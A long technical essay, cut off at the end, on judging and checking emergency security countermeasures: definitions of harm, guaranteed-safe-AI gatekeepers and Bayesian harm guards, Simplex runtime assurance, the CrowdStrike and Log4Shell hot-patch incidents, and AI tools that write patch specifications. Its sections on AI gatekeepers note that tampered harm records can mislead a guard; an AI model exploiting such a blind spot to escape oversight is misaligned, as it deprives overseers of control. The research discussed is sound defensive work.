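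The definition has a gap because σ is a whole execution rather than a single request. A monitor that permanently shuts the service down at the first out-of-range request is sound. It is also transparent, because an execution that includes request 12 violates the policy, and transparency doesn't protect any part of such an execution, including later requests from honest clients. To rule out this monitor, the designer has to require transparency for each client or each request separately.

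### Conditions that held at the start

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposes giving a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, two kinds of condition so that it avoids harmful side effects. For example, a software agent might free disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. In the definitions of these conditions, w₀ is the state before the plan starts, and w₁ to wₙ are the states after each of its actions.

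- dont-disturb(C): if C holds in w₀, it holds in every later state.
- restore(C): if C holds in w₀, it holds in wₙ.

Suppose the operators must restart the record service to install A, and the restart takes ten seconds. The plan violates dont-disturb("clients can get record 3") but satisfies restore for the same condition. Both dont-disturb and restore let the planner ignore any condition that was already false at the start. For example, if the key is no longer secret at the start, the planner does not have to replace it.

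In the kind of planning that Weld and Etzioni built on, nothing changes unless the planner changes it. The world at the start is therefore the same as the world without the plan, and harm can be judged against either. During an attack the two differ, because the attacker also changes the world. Disconnecting a network violates dont-disturb("the network is running") even if the attacker was about to bring it down anyway.

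### Harm as a comparison

Philosophers have mostly preferred the second standard. On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. Let a be the action taken, ā a default action to compare it with, y the actual outcome and U(y) how good that outcome is for the person. The harm is the average of

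max{0, U(y*) − U(y)},

where y* ranges over the outcomes that ā might have produced, given what in fact happened. Benefit is the same with the two terms swapped. The expected gain from choosing a over ā then equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% survive. But treatment 1 kills nobody, so its expected harm is zero. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without treatment. They suggest subtracting λ times the harm from the value of each outcome, where λ expresses how much worse it is to cause a loss than to fail to prevent one. With any positive λ, treatment 1 scores higher, which matches doctors' preference.

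Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it causes her outcome to fall below that level. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the amount of harm is the largest value of

min(d, u′) − u,

where d is the default, u the value of the actual outcome and u′ the value of an alternative that the event prevented. If this is negative, the harm is zero. With a customary tip of 20% as the default, a diner who leaves 15% but could have left 30% harms the waiter by 5 points. If he leaves 20%, he merely fails to benefit the waiter further.

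The two approaches can disagree when something else would have caused the same loss. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone there. Under a simple comparison with doing nothing, the drone did no harm, because the refugees would have died anyway. Richens and colleagues therefore offer a more elaborate measure for complicated cases. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that lets them hold some facts fixed as they actually were, such as that the rebels never attacked. They can then say the drone harmed the refugees.

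### Yesterday's service or the service without action

These definitions don't specify the default, and the choice of default can determine whether a countermeasure counts as harmful. Suppose attackers are inside a hospital's network. If the staff disconnect it and work on paper, they can provide 40% of normal service. If they leave it connected, there is an 80% chance that the attack succeeds and service falls to 10%, and a 20% chance that it fails and service stays at 100%. They could also disconnect a single ward, which would keep service at 70%.

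| Compared with | Service | Loss from disconnecting the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | 100% | 60 points |
| Doing nothing, on average | 28% | None |
| Doing nothing, if the attack would have failed | 100% | 60 points |
| Disconnecting one ward | 70% | 30 points |

Disconnecting is harmful compared with yesterday's service but harmless compared with the service expected without action. People who agree to compare it with doing nothing can still disagree about whether it is harmful, because the answer depends on whether they average over the possible outcomes before or after looking for losses. Richens and colleagues' formula counts the 60-point loss in the 20% of cases where the attack would have failed, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 60 = 12 points. Disconnecting gains 30 points in the other 80%, so the expected benefit is 0.8 × 30 = 24 points. A rule that forbids any expected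 harm therefore forbids disconnecting, although it improves the expected service by 12 points. With their penalty, disconnecting is better than doing nothing only if λ, the weight given to harm, is below 1.

Beckers and colleagues regard such disputes as a strength of their definition, because it shows what people are arguing about. In one of their examples, an automated system misses a tumour that a human would probably have found. The patient's family compares the outcome with a human diagnosis, while the hospital compares it with what its generally more accurate system could have achieved. In another, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse collision, injuring its passenger, Bob. He is better off than if the car had done nothing, but he claims he could have avoided any injury if it had alerted him. Anyone disconnected by an emergency countermeasure could make the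 same complaint. A hospital would probably do better to choose its baseline before an attack, since afterwards each party can pick the one that suits it.

Someone also has to decide whose losses count. C keeps honest clients from getting their records but protects the owner of the key, and every countermeasure that works leaves the attacker worse off. If the attack only steals the key, clients can still get their records when nobody acts. C and D therefore harm clients compared with either baseline, provided a refusal counts as a loss. B harms nobody compared with doing nothing, but neither does leaving the service unpatched, so a team must also require that the attack stop.

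### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The staff can't know in advance whether the attack will succeed, so they can at most limit the probability of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this for AI systems with three components. A world model describes an action's effects mathematically. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, possibly with a probability attached. A verifier checks the action against the specification and produces a guarantee that others can audit. The paper uses "safety" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider do, to mean any important requirement of correct behaviour, and cites Beckers and colleagues for one possible way to define harm.

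A hospital could check a countermeasure the same way. The world model would describe which equipment depends on the network. The specification might require the probability of a patient missing an urgent drug to stay below one in ten thousand, and the verifier would try to prove that disconnecting meets this limit. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and that it be conservative where it can't be exact.

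*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, distinguishes three strengths of guarantee: a proof that something never happens, a proven upper limit on its probability, and an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computing time. The last is the least useful in an emergency, because the team may have to stop the computation while the estimate is still too low.

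### Listening to the most pessimistic plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how to set an upper limit on the probability of harm when nobody knows which model of the world is right. Their oracle predicts probabilities rather than testing for failures. They imagine a committee whose members each hold a different theory, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee adopts its most pessimistic member's estimate of harm, that estimate can't be lower than the right member's.

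Some theories fit the evidence badly and should count for less, so the system multiplies each theory's prior weight by how well the theory predicted the observations so far. Bengio and colleagues first prove a result for observations drawn independently from one fixed process. After enough observations, the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm gives a valid upper limit on harm. An attacker who adapts to what he sees violates the independence assumption, so their second result matters more here.

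For the second result, rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. Let p be the prior weight of the true theory. If α < δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability predicted by any theory kept.

For example, suppose the hospital starts with three equally weighted theories of how its pharmacy depends on the network. Under these theories, the probability that disconnecting will harm a patient is 1%, 20% and 50%, respectively. A guarantee that holds with 95% probability requires α to be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017, so the hospital sets it to 0.015. If early evidence shifts the weights to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the hospital has to keep all three theories and the limit is 50%. If further evidence shifts them to 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the third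 theory drops out and the limit falls to 20%.

Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions and gradually learned their rewards. A reward above a certain size caused an explosion and ended the episode. With α close to 0, the guard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At that setting, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Guards with intermediate values did about as well as a simpler one that averaged over all the theories.

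The agent gave equal prior weight to 1,024 theories, and the true one was always among them. Even so, a 95% guarantee would have required α below 0.00005.

### When the true theory isn't on the list

The guarantee requires p to be greater than zero, and a new threat puts this in doubt. Before the attack, the operators of the record service might have considered dozens of theories about their clients and machines. If every theory assumed that each response was either a record or an error, the true theory had zero weight, and multiplying that weight by any amount of evidence would leave it at zero.

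Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is not among those considered and the observations are independent, the weight concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the true theory's. This gives a defender little assurance, because a theory can predict a million ordinary requests perfectly and still be wrong about request 12.

The operators could add a vague theory in which anything might go wrong, but if it predicts harm from every action, the guard will refuse every action until the evidence rules that theory out. This is safe in the simulation, where the episode ends when the guard rejects all ten actions, but during an attack, rejecting every countermeasure lets the attack continue. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems. They also hope to find limits that need only partial explanations of the world, which might remove the need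 for one complete and correct theory.

An attacker who can falsify the records of harm creates a further difficulty. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when the system records it. Both predict the same observations until the recording fails, after which the evidence favours the theory about records, which is the wrong one. They suggest treating tampering as a harm in its own right, so that an AI system can avoid causing it. This defence comes too late if an attacker has already altered the hospital's monitoring.

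### Andrew Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build an adequate world model for the most serious threats. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argues that proofs concern systems of symbols, and that guarantees about the physical world will at best be rough and short-lived. For example, engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but their proof didn't cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson also points out that a model needs detailed measurements of initial conditions, which are often unobtainable. And someone who receives a proof about a machine can't easily tell whether it describes the machine they have.

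His objections apply more strongly to harm than to most other requirements. "No read outside the ten records" is about a program, but "no patient misses an urgent drug" also depends on nurses, deliveries and whether anyone can find the paper charts.

One reader commenting on Dickson's post found a similar problem within software. It may be feasible to prove that a program resists attack, but it is much harder to prove that it will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. That proof would need a model of every system the program might affect. A patch that slightly changes a program's outgoing messages raises the same worry. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part design only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world.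 He would rather spend the time examining the threats directly.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, replied to Dickson that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. This is a good answer for future systems but doesn't help much with a system already under attack. Omohundro expects a difficult period in which older systems remain vulnerable.

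Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a British research programme in this area, disputes Dickson's claim that the approach promises a failure rate of zero. The approach promises a limit on the probability of harm, which can be above zero. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove a system safe, and it doesn't need a full description of the starting conditions. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body. According to the reply, one could instead check whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, and reject the virus if so.

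The author admits that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Such caution has the same fault as countermeasure D. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* denies that cautious models can be both true and informative, and adds that monitoring a system for anomalies would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The objection to monitoring seems wrong, because the guarantee covers only the model, and monitoring can reveal when the model no longer fits. The objection to cautious models is harder to answer in general. A team can probably prove that no traffic leaves a disconnected ward, but it can't prove nearly as much about the patients. The reply recommends the approach for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as managing an electricity grid, and not for problems that depend on what individual people do.

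### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas since mid-2024. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could control critical physical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified gatekeeper.

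It has since changed course twice. ARIA (2025) said in an interview that it had dropped the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI because Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the necessary abilities soon. It moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for writing and checking mathematical models and proofs. ARIA then cancelled its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it is now funding eight projects with £22 million. Earlier projects on physical systems, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to their scheduled end.

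ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, and doesn't say that physical systems proved too hard to model. Ammann, the new director, adds in her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The plan still lists medical devices and water treatment as possible later uses. Its example specification limits the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", which makes inaction the baseline.

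The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its new projects concern software and hardware, so it will probably provide more evidence about whether AI can make proofs easy to produce than about whether anyone can model a hospital ward.

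## Requiring that the countermeasure can be undone

Some engineers would let a team use a countermeasure that nobody has proved correct, as long as the team can always return to something it trusts. For example, a hospital may know how to reconnect a ward even if it can't predict how disconnecting the ward will affect patients. The engineers need to prove only that the return will work, which they can study long before an attack. Control engineers have developed this idea furthest, because they often want to run aircraft or power networks with software that is too complicated to verify.

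### The Simplex architecture

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have verified Bubble Sort, a slow way to put a list in order, but can't verify a faster and more complicated program. They can still use the fast program if they check its output and give it a time limit. A small verified component stops it from adding, changing or deleting items, and one pass through the list shows whether the items are in order. If the answer is wrong or late, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The final list is correct no matter who wrote the fast program, and Sha notes that a human could even do the sorting.

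Commands to a machine are harder to check, because people may not be able to tell whether a particular movement of an aircraft's rudder is correct. Sha's solution is to allow a command of unknown correctness if it will leave the system in a state that a simpler, trusted controller can handle. The Simplex architecture therefore has an unverified controller that normally runs the system, a verified backup, and a switch that gives the backup control before the system reaches a state the backup can't handle. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose complex normal flight software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that a second controller, based on the older 747's, can manage. In an emergency, the unverified controller could be software that a team has just written to stop an attack.

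*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. The recoverable states, R, are admissible states from which the backup can keep the system inside R forever. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state exactly when the switch has to act. Let x be the current state, u the command that the unverified controller proposes, η the time until the next check, and U the set of unsafe states. The backup must take over if

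Reach≤η(x, u) ∩ U ≠ ∅ or Reach=η(x, u) ⊄ R.

That is, it takes over if the command could lead to an unsafe state before the next check or an unrecoverable state at that check. A system that starts in R and follows this rule stays safe, because each period under the unverified controller passes only through safe states and ends in R, where the backup can still take over.

### A tank with a two-second delay

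*The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995) describes a water tank whose level must stay between 1 and 12 inches. The level rises by 1 inch per second when the pump is on and falls by 2 inches per second when it is off. Signals to the pump take two seconds to have an effect. The controller signals "off" when the level rises to 10 inches and "on" when it falls to 5. The level then rises at most another 2 inches, to 12, or falls at most another 4, to 1.

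This controller can serve as the backup. Suppose an unverified controller is in charge and proposes to leave the pump running, and the switch checks the tank once a second.

| Level now | Level at next check | Peak if the backup takes over then | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 12 | Continue |
| 9 | 10 | 12 | Continue |
| 9.5 | 10.5 | 12.5 | Switch now |
| 11 | 12 | 14 | Too late |

If the backup takes over at 10 inches or below, it signals "off" when the level reaches 10, and the level peaks at 12. At 9.5 inches the tank is safe and will still be safe a second later, but by then the backup couldn't keep the level within its limit. The switch must therefore act whenever the level is above 9 inches. A common way to find such a threshold is to shrink the recoverable set by the largest possible change in one period, which here is 1 inch.

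The last row matters during an attack, when the attackers may already have brought the tank to 11 inches. Switching immediately would still let it reach 13. The theorem doesn't apply in that case because the system didn't start in a recoverable state.

Most systems have too many variables for a table like this. Damare and colleagues use a barrier certificate, a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and that the backup can keep from falling below zero. Their method estimates h one period ahead, subtracts the largest possible error in the estimate, and switches to the backup if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the system is too close to its operating limits for the error estimate to be reliable. They tested this on a simulated microgrid (a small local power network) in which a neural network controlled the voltage. The grid stayed safe even when they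 attacked the neural network.

Those attacks targeted the component that Simplex already treats as untrusted. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller and depends on the backup and the switch running correctly. The recoverable set can also change. If attackers open another inlet, so that the level rises by 3 inches per second while the pump runs, a backup that signals "off" at 10 inches will let the level reach 16. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage can likewise change how a system responds and invalidate the original design.

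### Checking the way back while the system runs

A team under attack probably has no verified backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for one by checking each escape plan just before the system might need it:

1. The unverified controller proposes its next command.
2. An unverified backup extends this command into a plan for returning to safety.
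3. A trusted decision module simulates the plan. If the outcome is uncertain, it calculates every state the plan could lead to.
4. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and the system carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the system follows the plan it stored earlier.

A plan has to keep the system safe forever, with the system repeating the last command after it has carried out the others. For example, a car might pull over and stop, and a group of aircraft might fly in circles that don't cross. No single command keeps the water tank safe forever, since it eventually overflows with the pump on and empties with the pump off. Its plan would have to end in a repeating cycle of commands, an extension that Mehmood and colleagues mention but don't develop.

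The safety proof shows that the stored plan is always safe from the current state, because the system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan. Mehmood and colleagues note that a module could achieve this by rejecting every new plan. They therefore prove in a second theorem that the unverified controller keeps control if its commands are always recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

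In one simulation, three F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle. Their collision-avoidance system used neural networks designed for two aircraft, and it let two of the jets pass within 175 feet of each other. Anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. When Black-Box Simplex enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet, although both the main controller and the backup sometimes proposed unsafe manoeuvres.

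These results depend on an accurate model of the aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this a demanding requirement, because conventional control theory also needs an accurate model, but a conventional controller doesn't usually face someone trying to make its model wrong. Finding the recoverable states also remains difficult. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats describing the set of these states as the constraint on designing a safe switch.

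### Restarting a computer that the attacker controls

An attacker who takes over the whole computer can disable the switch too. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, deal with this by restarting the computer before the attacker has time to do physical damage. After each restart, the computer loads its software from read-only memory and keeps its network connections closed. A safety controller runs the machinery while the computer works out how long it can safely operate before the next restart. The computer then sets a separate hardware timer and reconnects. The timer accepts only one setting per restart, so an attacker who breaks in can't change it.

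Let δ be the time until the restart begins, T the time it takes, and T′ the time the safety controller then needs to bring the system back to a recoverable state. The chosen δ must satisfy three conditions, whatever the attacker does:

- The system remains admissible for δ + T.
- It remains admissible while the safety controller runs for a further T′.
- It is in a recoverable state at the end of T′.

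Suppose the tank is at 7 inches with the pump running, and a restart takes one second. If the attacker keeps the pump on, the level rises during the δ seconds before the restart, the restart and the two-second signal delay, so δ can be at most 2 if the level is to stay within the 12-inch limit. If the attacker turns the pump off as soon as he can, the level is back at 7 inches when the restart ends, and the safety controller has enough time to turn the pump on again. The level in a real tank would usually change much more slowly, and the system would need fewer restarts. Abdi and colleagues expect the overhead to be negligible for a temperature controller but higher for an unstable system such as an aircraft.

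The method assumes that sensors report correctly and that the attacker can't physically interfere with them. It also reloads software that may still contain the flaw the attacker used, so he may get back in. Abdi and colleagues can tolerate this because they guarantee the safety of the machinery rather than the security of the computer.

An emergency countermeasure could also have a timer, so that it expires unless somebody renews it. A hurried filter then wouldn't stay in place for years just because everyone had forgotten it. But the team has to decide what replaces the countermeasure, because if countermeasure C expires and the record service returns to its original software, request 12 works again.

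### Countermeasures whose mistakes cost little

A team can also choose a countermeasure whose mistakes do little harm before anyone corrects them. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delay* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) describes pH, a system built for this kind of response, which Wagner and Soto later studied. When a program makes an unusual sequence of system calls, pH delays or aborts its calls. A false alarm may delay an honest user by a fraction of a second, while an attack that needs many calls becomes very slow.

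In one test, an attack on a login server started a command shell whose system calls were each delayed by 0.64 seconds. At that rate, 125 calls take 80 seconds, which might lead an intruder to think the attack had failed. Aborting the call that starts a new program stopped the attack completely, but the attack code kept retrying in an endless loop.

But delays can also do harm. Somayaji and Forrest acknowledge that the profiles of some large programs may never stabilize, so those programs could keep triggering delays. A two-second delay to the tank's pump can lose the tank 4 inches of water. Slowing the record service would hardly help, since a single response reveals the whole key, even if it is slow.

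Staged release limits the number of machines that a mistake can affect. A team installs the countermeasure on a small group first, watches for problems, and then extends it to larger groups. This works well for crashes, which appear quickly, but not for a new weakness that produces no symptoms. Staging also leaves the later groups exposed to the threat for longer. Against a worm as fast as Slammer, a release that waited an hour between groups would have protected few machines.

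### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

The CrowdStrike data file that crashed millions of computers was meant as a defence. The company's Falcon software regularly receives files describing suspicious behaviour so that it can recognise new attacks without code changes. The 19 July update added two descriptions of attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company's validator checked the file as if Falcon would supply 21 values for each comparison, but Falcon supplied only 20. Tests and earlier files had hidden the mismatch because they accepted anything as the 21st value, so Falcon never had to read it. One of the new descriptions required a specific 21st value. When Falcon tried to read that value, the code had no bounds check, so Falcon read past the end of its list and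 crashed Windows. The record service had almost the same flaw.

The validator checked the file against a written definition instead of against the code that would use it. Loading the file into the real software on a test machine and triggering one comparison would very likely have exposed the problem. Trying to prove that Falcon never reads outside its list would very likely have exposed it too, and would have required no knowledge of named pipes.

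Sending a corrected file wasn't enough to bring back the crashed machines. Part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel and loads early during startup to catch malicious software that also starts early. A machine with the bad file could therefore crash again before it downloaded a good one. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems entered reboot loops. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of the usual number were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, a level within the normal weekly variation.

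In Simplex's terms, a machine is recoverable if it can stay running long enough to receive a correction. The update left machines unable to do this, and nothing checked beforehand whether it would. Falcon could apply the idea in Black-Box Simplex by keeping the last file that worked and returning to it automatically after a crash, without needing the network.

CrowdStrike has since added the bounds check and tests for every field. It now releases updates in stages, with observation periods and rollback, and gives customers more control over when they receive them. If the first stage had contained 1% of the affected machines, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million.

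### Amazon's hot patch for Log4Shell

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, that let attackers run their own code remotely. Within days of its discovery in December 2021, Amazon released a hot patch, which repairs programs while they run. TechTarget's *AWS Log4Shell hot patch vulnerable to privilege escalation* confirms that the patch mitigated both Log4Shell and a related flaw, so it would presumably have passed an attack replay.

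Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports in *AWS's Log4Shell Hot Patch Vulnerable to Container Escape and Privilege Escalation* that the patch also endangered machines running containers, which isolate programs from one another and from the host machine. The patch looked for Java processes to repair, but didn't ensure that the new Java processes ran within the container's restrictions (The Hacker News, 2022). A malicious container could exploit this to run code with full administrative rights on the host, and ordinary programs outside containers could gain the same rights. The vulnerabilities had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

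The team would have found the mistake by checking that no process the patch starts has more rights than the program it is repairing. They could have stated this requirement without understanding Log4Shell, and tested it by running the patch on a container and comparing the rights before and after. Comparing the output of ordinary Java programs would probably not have revealed the mistake, because programs that aren't malicious don't try to escape the container.

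The hot patch was easy to undo. iTnews' *When AWS fixed Log4Shell, it created new vulnerabilities* quotes Unit 42's advice that disabling or upgrading the patch would fix the vulnerability. But a team undoes a countermeasure only when it has a reason to, and the patch gave no visible sign of trouble. Unit 42 published its findings in April 2022, about four months after the first release. Removing the patch then would have prevented further escapes but would not have reversed earlier ones.

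### Acting now or waiting a day

Whether to use a countermeasure that has passed only partial checks depends on what happens if it is wrong, and also on what happens without it. Let A be the expected loss from the attack if the team waits for full checks, r the share of that loss that would remain if the countermeasure ran normally, q the probability that it fails badly, and D the total loss if it does. Acting now is better if

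(1 − q)rA + qD < A.

Suppose a company can install a patch today or spend a day testing it. If it waits, it has a 10% chance of an intrusion costing $2 million, so the expected loss A is $200,000. The patch would remove three-quarters of this risk, leaving $50,000. There is a 20% chance that the patch crashes the company's machines. If engineers can restore them remotely, the crash costs $50,000 and the company is again exposed to the original $200,000 risk. If somebody has to visit every machine, the crash costs $1 million.

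| Choice | Loss if the patch runs normally | Loss if it crashes machines | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a day | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Install everywhere, with remote recovery | $50,000 | $250,000 | $90,000 |
| Install everywhere, without remote recovery | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $240,000 |
| Try it on 5% of machines for an hour, without remote recovery | $56,000 | $250,000 | $95,000 |

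With remote recovery, installing the patch everywhere is better than waiting unless the chance of a crash exceeds 75%. Without it, the limit is about 16%. A team that has prepared a reliable rollback can therefore accept much weaker evidence that the patch is safe. Staged release helps nearly as much, because a crash would affect only one machine in twenty.

The calculation assumes that the company notices the failure quickly, as it would with a crash. A patch with a hidden weakness, like Amazon's, could stay in place for months, and being able to remove it would then do little to reduce the loss. The probabilities are also guesses when the attack is new, but the company can check whether its decision changes over the range it considers plausible. For example, if the chance of an intrusion within the day were 20% instead of 10%, even installing the patch everywhere without remote recovery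 would be better than waiting.

### Losses that no rollback repairs

A rollback cannot make a leaked secret private again. The operators of the record service can replace the key that request 12 exposed, but an attacker who has already used the old key to copy private files still has those files.

Deaths can't be reversed either. Sha describes an infusion pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. The system has to be safe even if the patient asks for too much, so it must refuse a dangerous dose. Simplex can do this only if someone has already classified the overdose as an inadmissible state. A team that relies on reversibility therefore still needs part of a specification, namely a list of the outcomes it can't undo.

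An attacker's foothold can survive a rollback too. Restoring a clean version of a program doesn't remove an account that the attacker created elsewhere. Restarting a computer from read-only memory cleans that computer, but not the other machines the attacker has reached from it.

Finally, the fallback may have the same flaw as the system it replaces. For example, last month's version of the record service also returns the key in response to request 12. The operators can avoid this flaw by falling back to refusing every request, as C does.

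## Having AI write the specification during the attack

While C refuses every request, the operators have some time to work out what the record service should do. Much of the answer already exists, but in several places. The code shows that there are ten records, the manual may describe what a client gets for a bad number, an old discussion among the developers may explain why nobody added a check, and request 12 shows what goes wrong without one. People might need days to find and read all this, but an AI model can read it in minutes and write what it learns as statements that a computer can check. The team could then use these statements as a specification and test or verify a countermeasure against it the same day.

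### Checking a patch against its own description

Developers usually explain what a patch is for when they propose it. Le-Cong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *PatchGuru*, use an AI model to turn that explanation into assertions, which are statements that a program checks as it runs. PatchGuru handles patches that change a single function:

1. It collects the patch's description, the developers' discussion and any linked bug report, and discards what is irrelevant.
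2. It extracts the function and the code it depends on.
3. The model writes assertions about what should stay the same, what should change and what is new, and chooses inputs to test them on.
4. PatchGuru runs the old and new versions side by side on those inputs. If every assertion holds, the model makes the assertions more general, adds unusual inputs and tries again.
5. If the new version violates an assertion, the model judges whether the patch or the assertion is wrong. PatchGuru warns the developers only if the model blames the patch.

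One patch was for Marshmallow, a Python library that checks data, which wrongly rejected addresses of local files such as file:///var/storage/somefile.zip. PatchGuru inferred that the old version should reject such addresses and the new one accept them, while both should treat ordinary web addresses as before. In step 4 it tried an address beginning with "FILE" in capitals, which the new version still rejected. A comparison like DeepDiff's would have missed this bug, because both versions rejected the address.

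Le-Cong and colleagues ran PatchGuru on 400 patches that four well-known Python projects had already accepted. It produced working assertions for 336 of them and issued 39 warnings, of which 24 were right. Seventeen of those were bugs in the code, 12 of them previously unknown. In the other seven, the code was fine but the description was wrong. Most of the 15 false alarms came from unrealistic test inputs, but in three cases the model had written a wrong assertion. Analyzing a patch took 8.9 minutes and cost $0.07 on average.

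These were recent patches of all kinds, not emergency responses to attacks. In an attack, the description would come from engineers who may not understand the flaw. If they think only request 12 is dangerous, they will describe B as "return an error for 12", and PatchGuru may infer that request 13 should behave as before. PatchGuru also assumes that the old code was correct, so if an assertion fails on the old version, it treats the failure as the model's mistake and rewrites the assertion.

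### Fixing the acceptance tests before writing the patch

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviRepair*, start earlier, with only a vulnerability report and the program's code. EviRepair uses several AI agents:

1. A coordinator suggests where the attacker's input enters the program and where it does damage.
2. Three agents investigate separately. One traces the path between those two points. Another builds a working attack and a test that distinguishes vulnerable from safe behaviour. The third lists the inputs that a repair must block and the legitimate behaviours it must preserve.
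3. A reviewer checks the evidence, partly by running the attack again, and sends back anything missing or contradictory. It may not accept a claim merely because several agents agree or because the report makes it.
4. The coordinator of the repair turns the findings into a table of cases with expected results. Claims that nobody could confirm go into the table as unverified.
5. Another agent writes a patch and runs every case. A final reviewer sees the patch and the results but not the writer's reasoning, and can demand changes.

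For the record service, the table might require an error for requests 10, 12 and 13, and the right record for requests 0, 3 and 9. Because the table exists before the patch, the patch's author can't adjust the requirements to suit the patch.

Shi and colleagues tested EviRepair on PatchEval, which contains 230 flaws in Go, Python and JavaScript programs and uses hidden tests to check each patch. EviRepair repaired an average of 79% of the flaws across three AI models, while the coding agents Codex and OpenCode repaired 70% and 72% with the same models. It scored 93% on SEC-bench, but Shen and colleagues showed that a high pass rate on that collection can be misleading.

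The largest gains on PatchEval were on authorisation flaws, which memory checkers can't detect. This suggests that the surrounding code often contains enough clues to work out who should have access to what. EviRepair did worse when a repair involved many files, and solved none of the few tasks that required changes to four or more. Its patch-writing stage also never revises the diagnosis, so if the table wrongly lists record 9 as out of range, the agents will work towards countermeasure D.

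### Deriving a model from a restaurant's payment system

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) goes further and checks a mathematical model. Dubray owns a Thai restaurant in Kirkland, Washington, and built its payment system with Anthropic's Claude models. The system must keep the register, the card terminal and the payment processor in agreement. The register can't communicate with the terminal directly, so it requests updates from the processor every two seconds. A customer may therefore pay just as an employee cancels the sale.

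Claude models also carried out the audit. They took six requirements from the code's comments and recovery procedures, including that no charge gets lost and that no customer pays twice. They then modelled the register, the processor, the customer, the staff and various failures, citing the source lines behind each rule. A lost charge, for example, is a state in which

- the processor has taken the money,
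- the register shows the sale as declined or cancelled,
- nobody has recorded a payment, and
- the register has left no note that would let it find the charge later.

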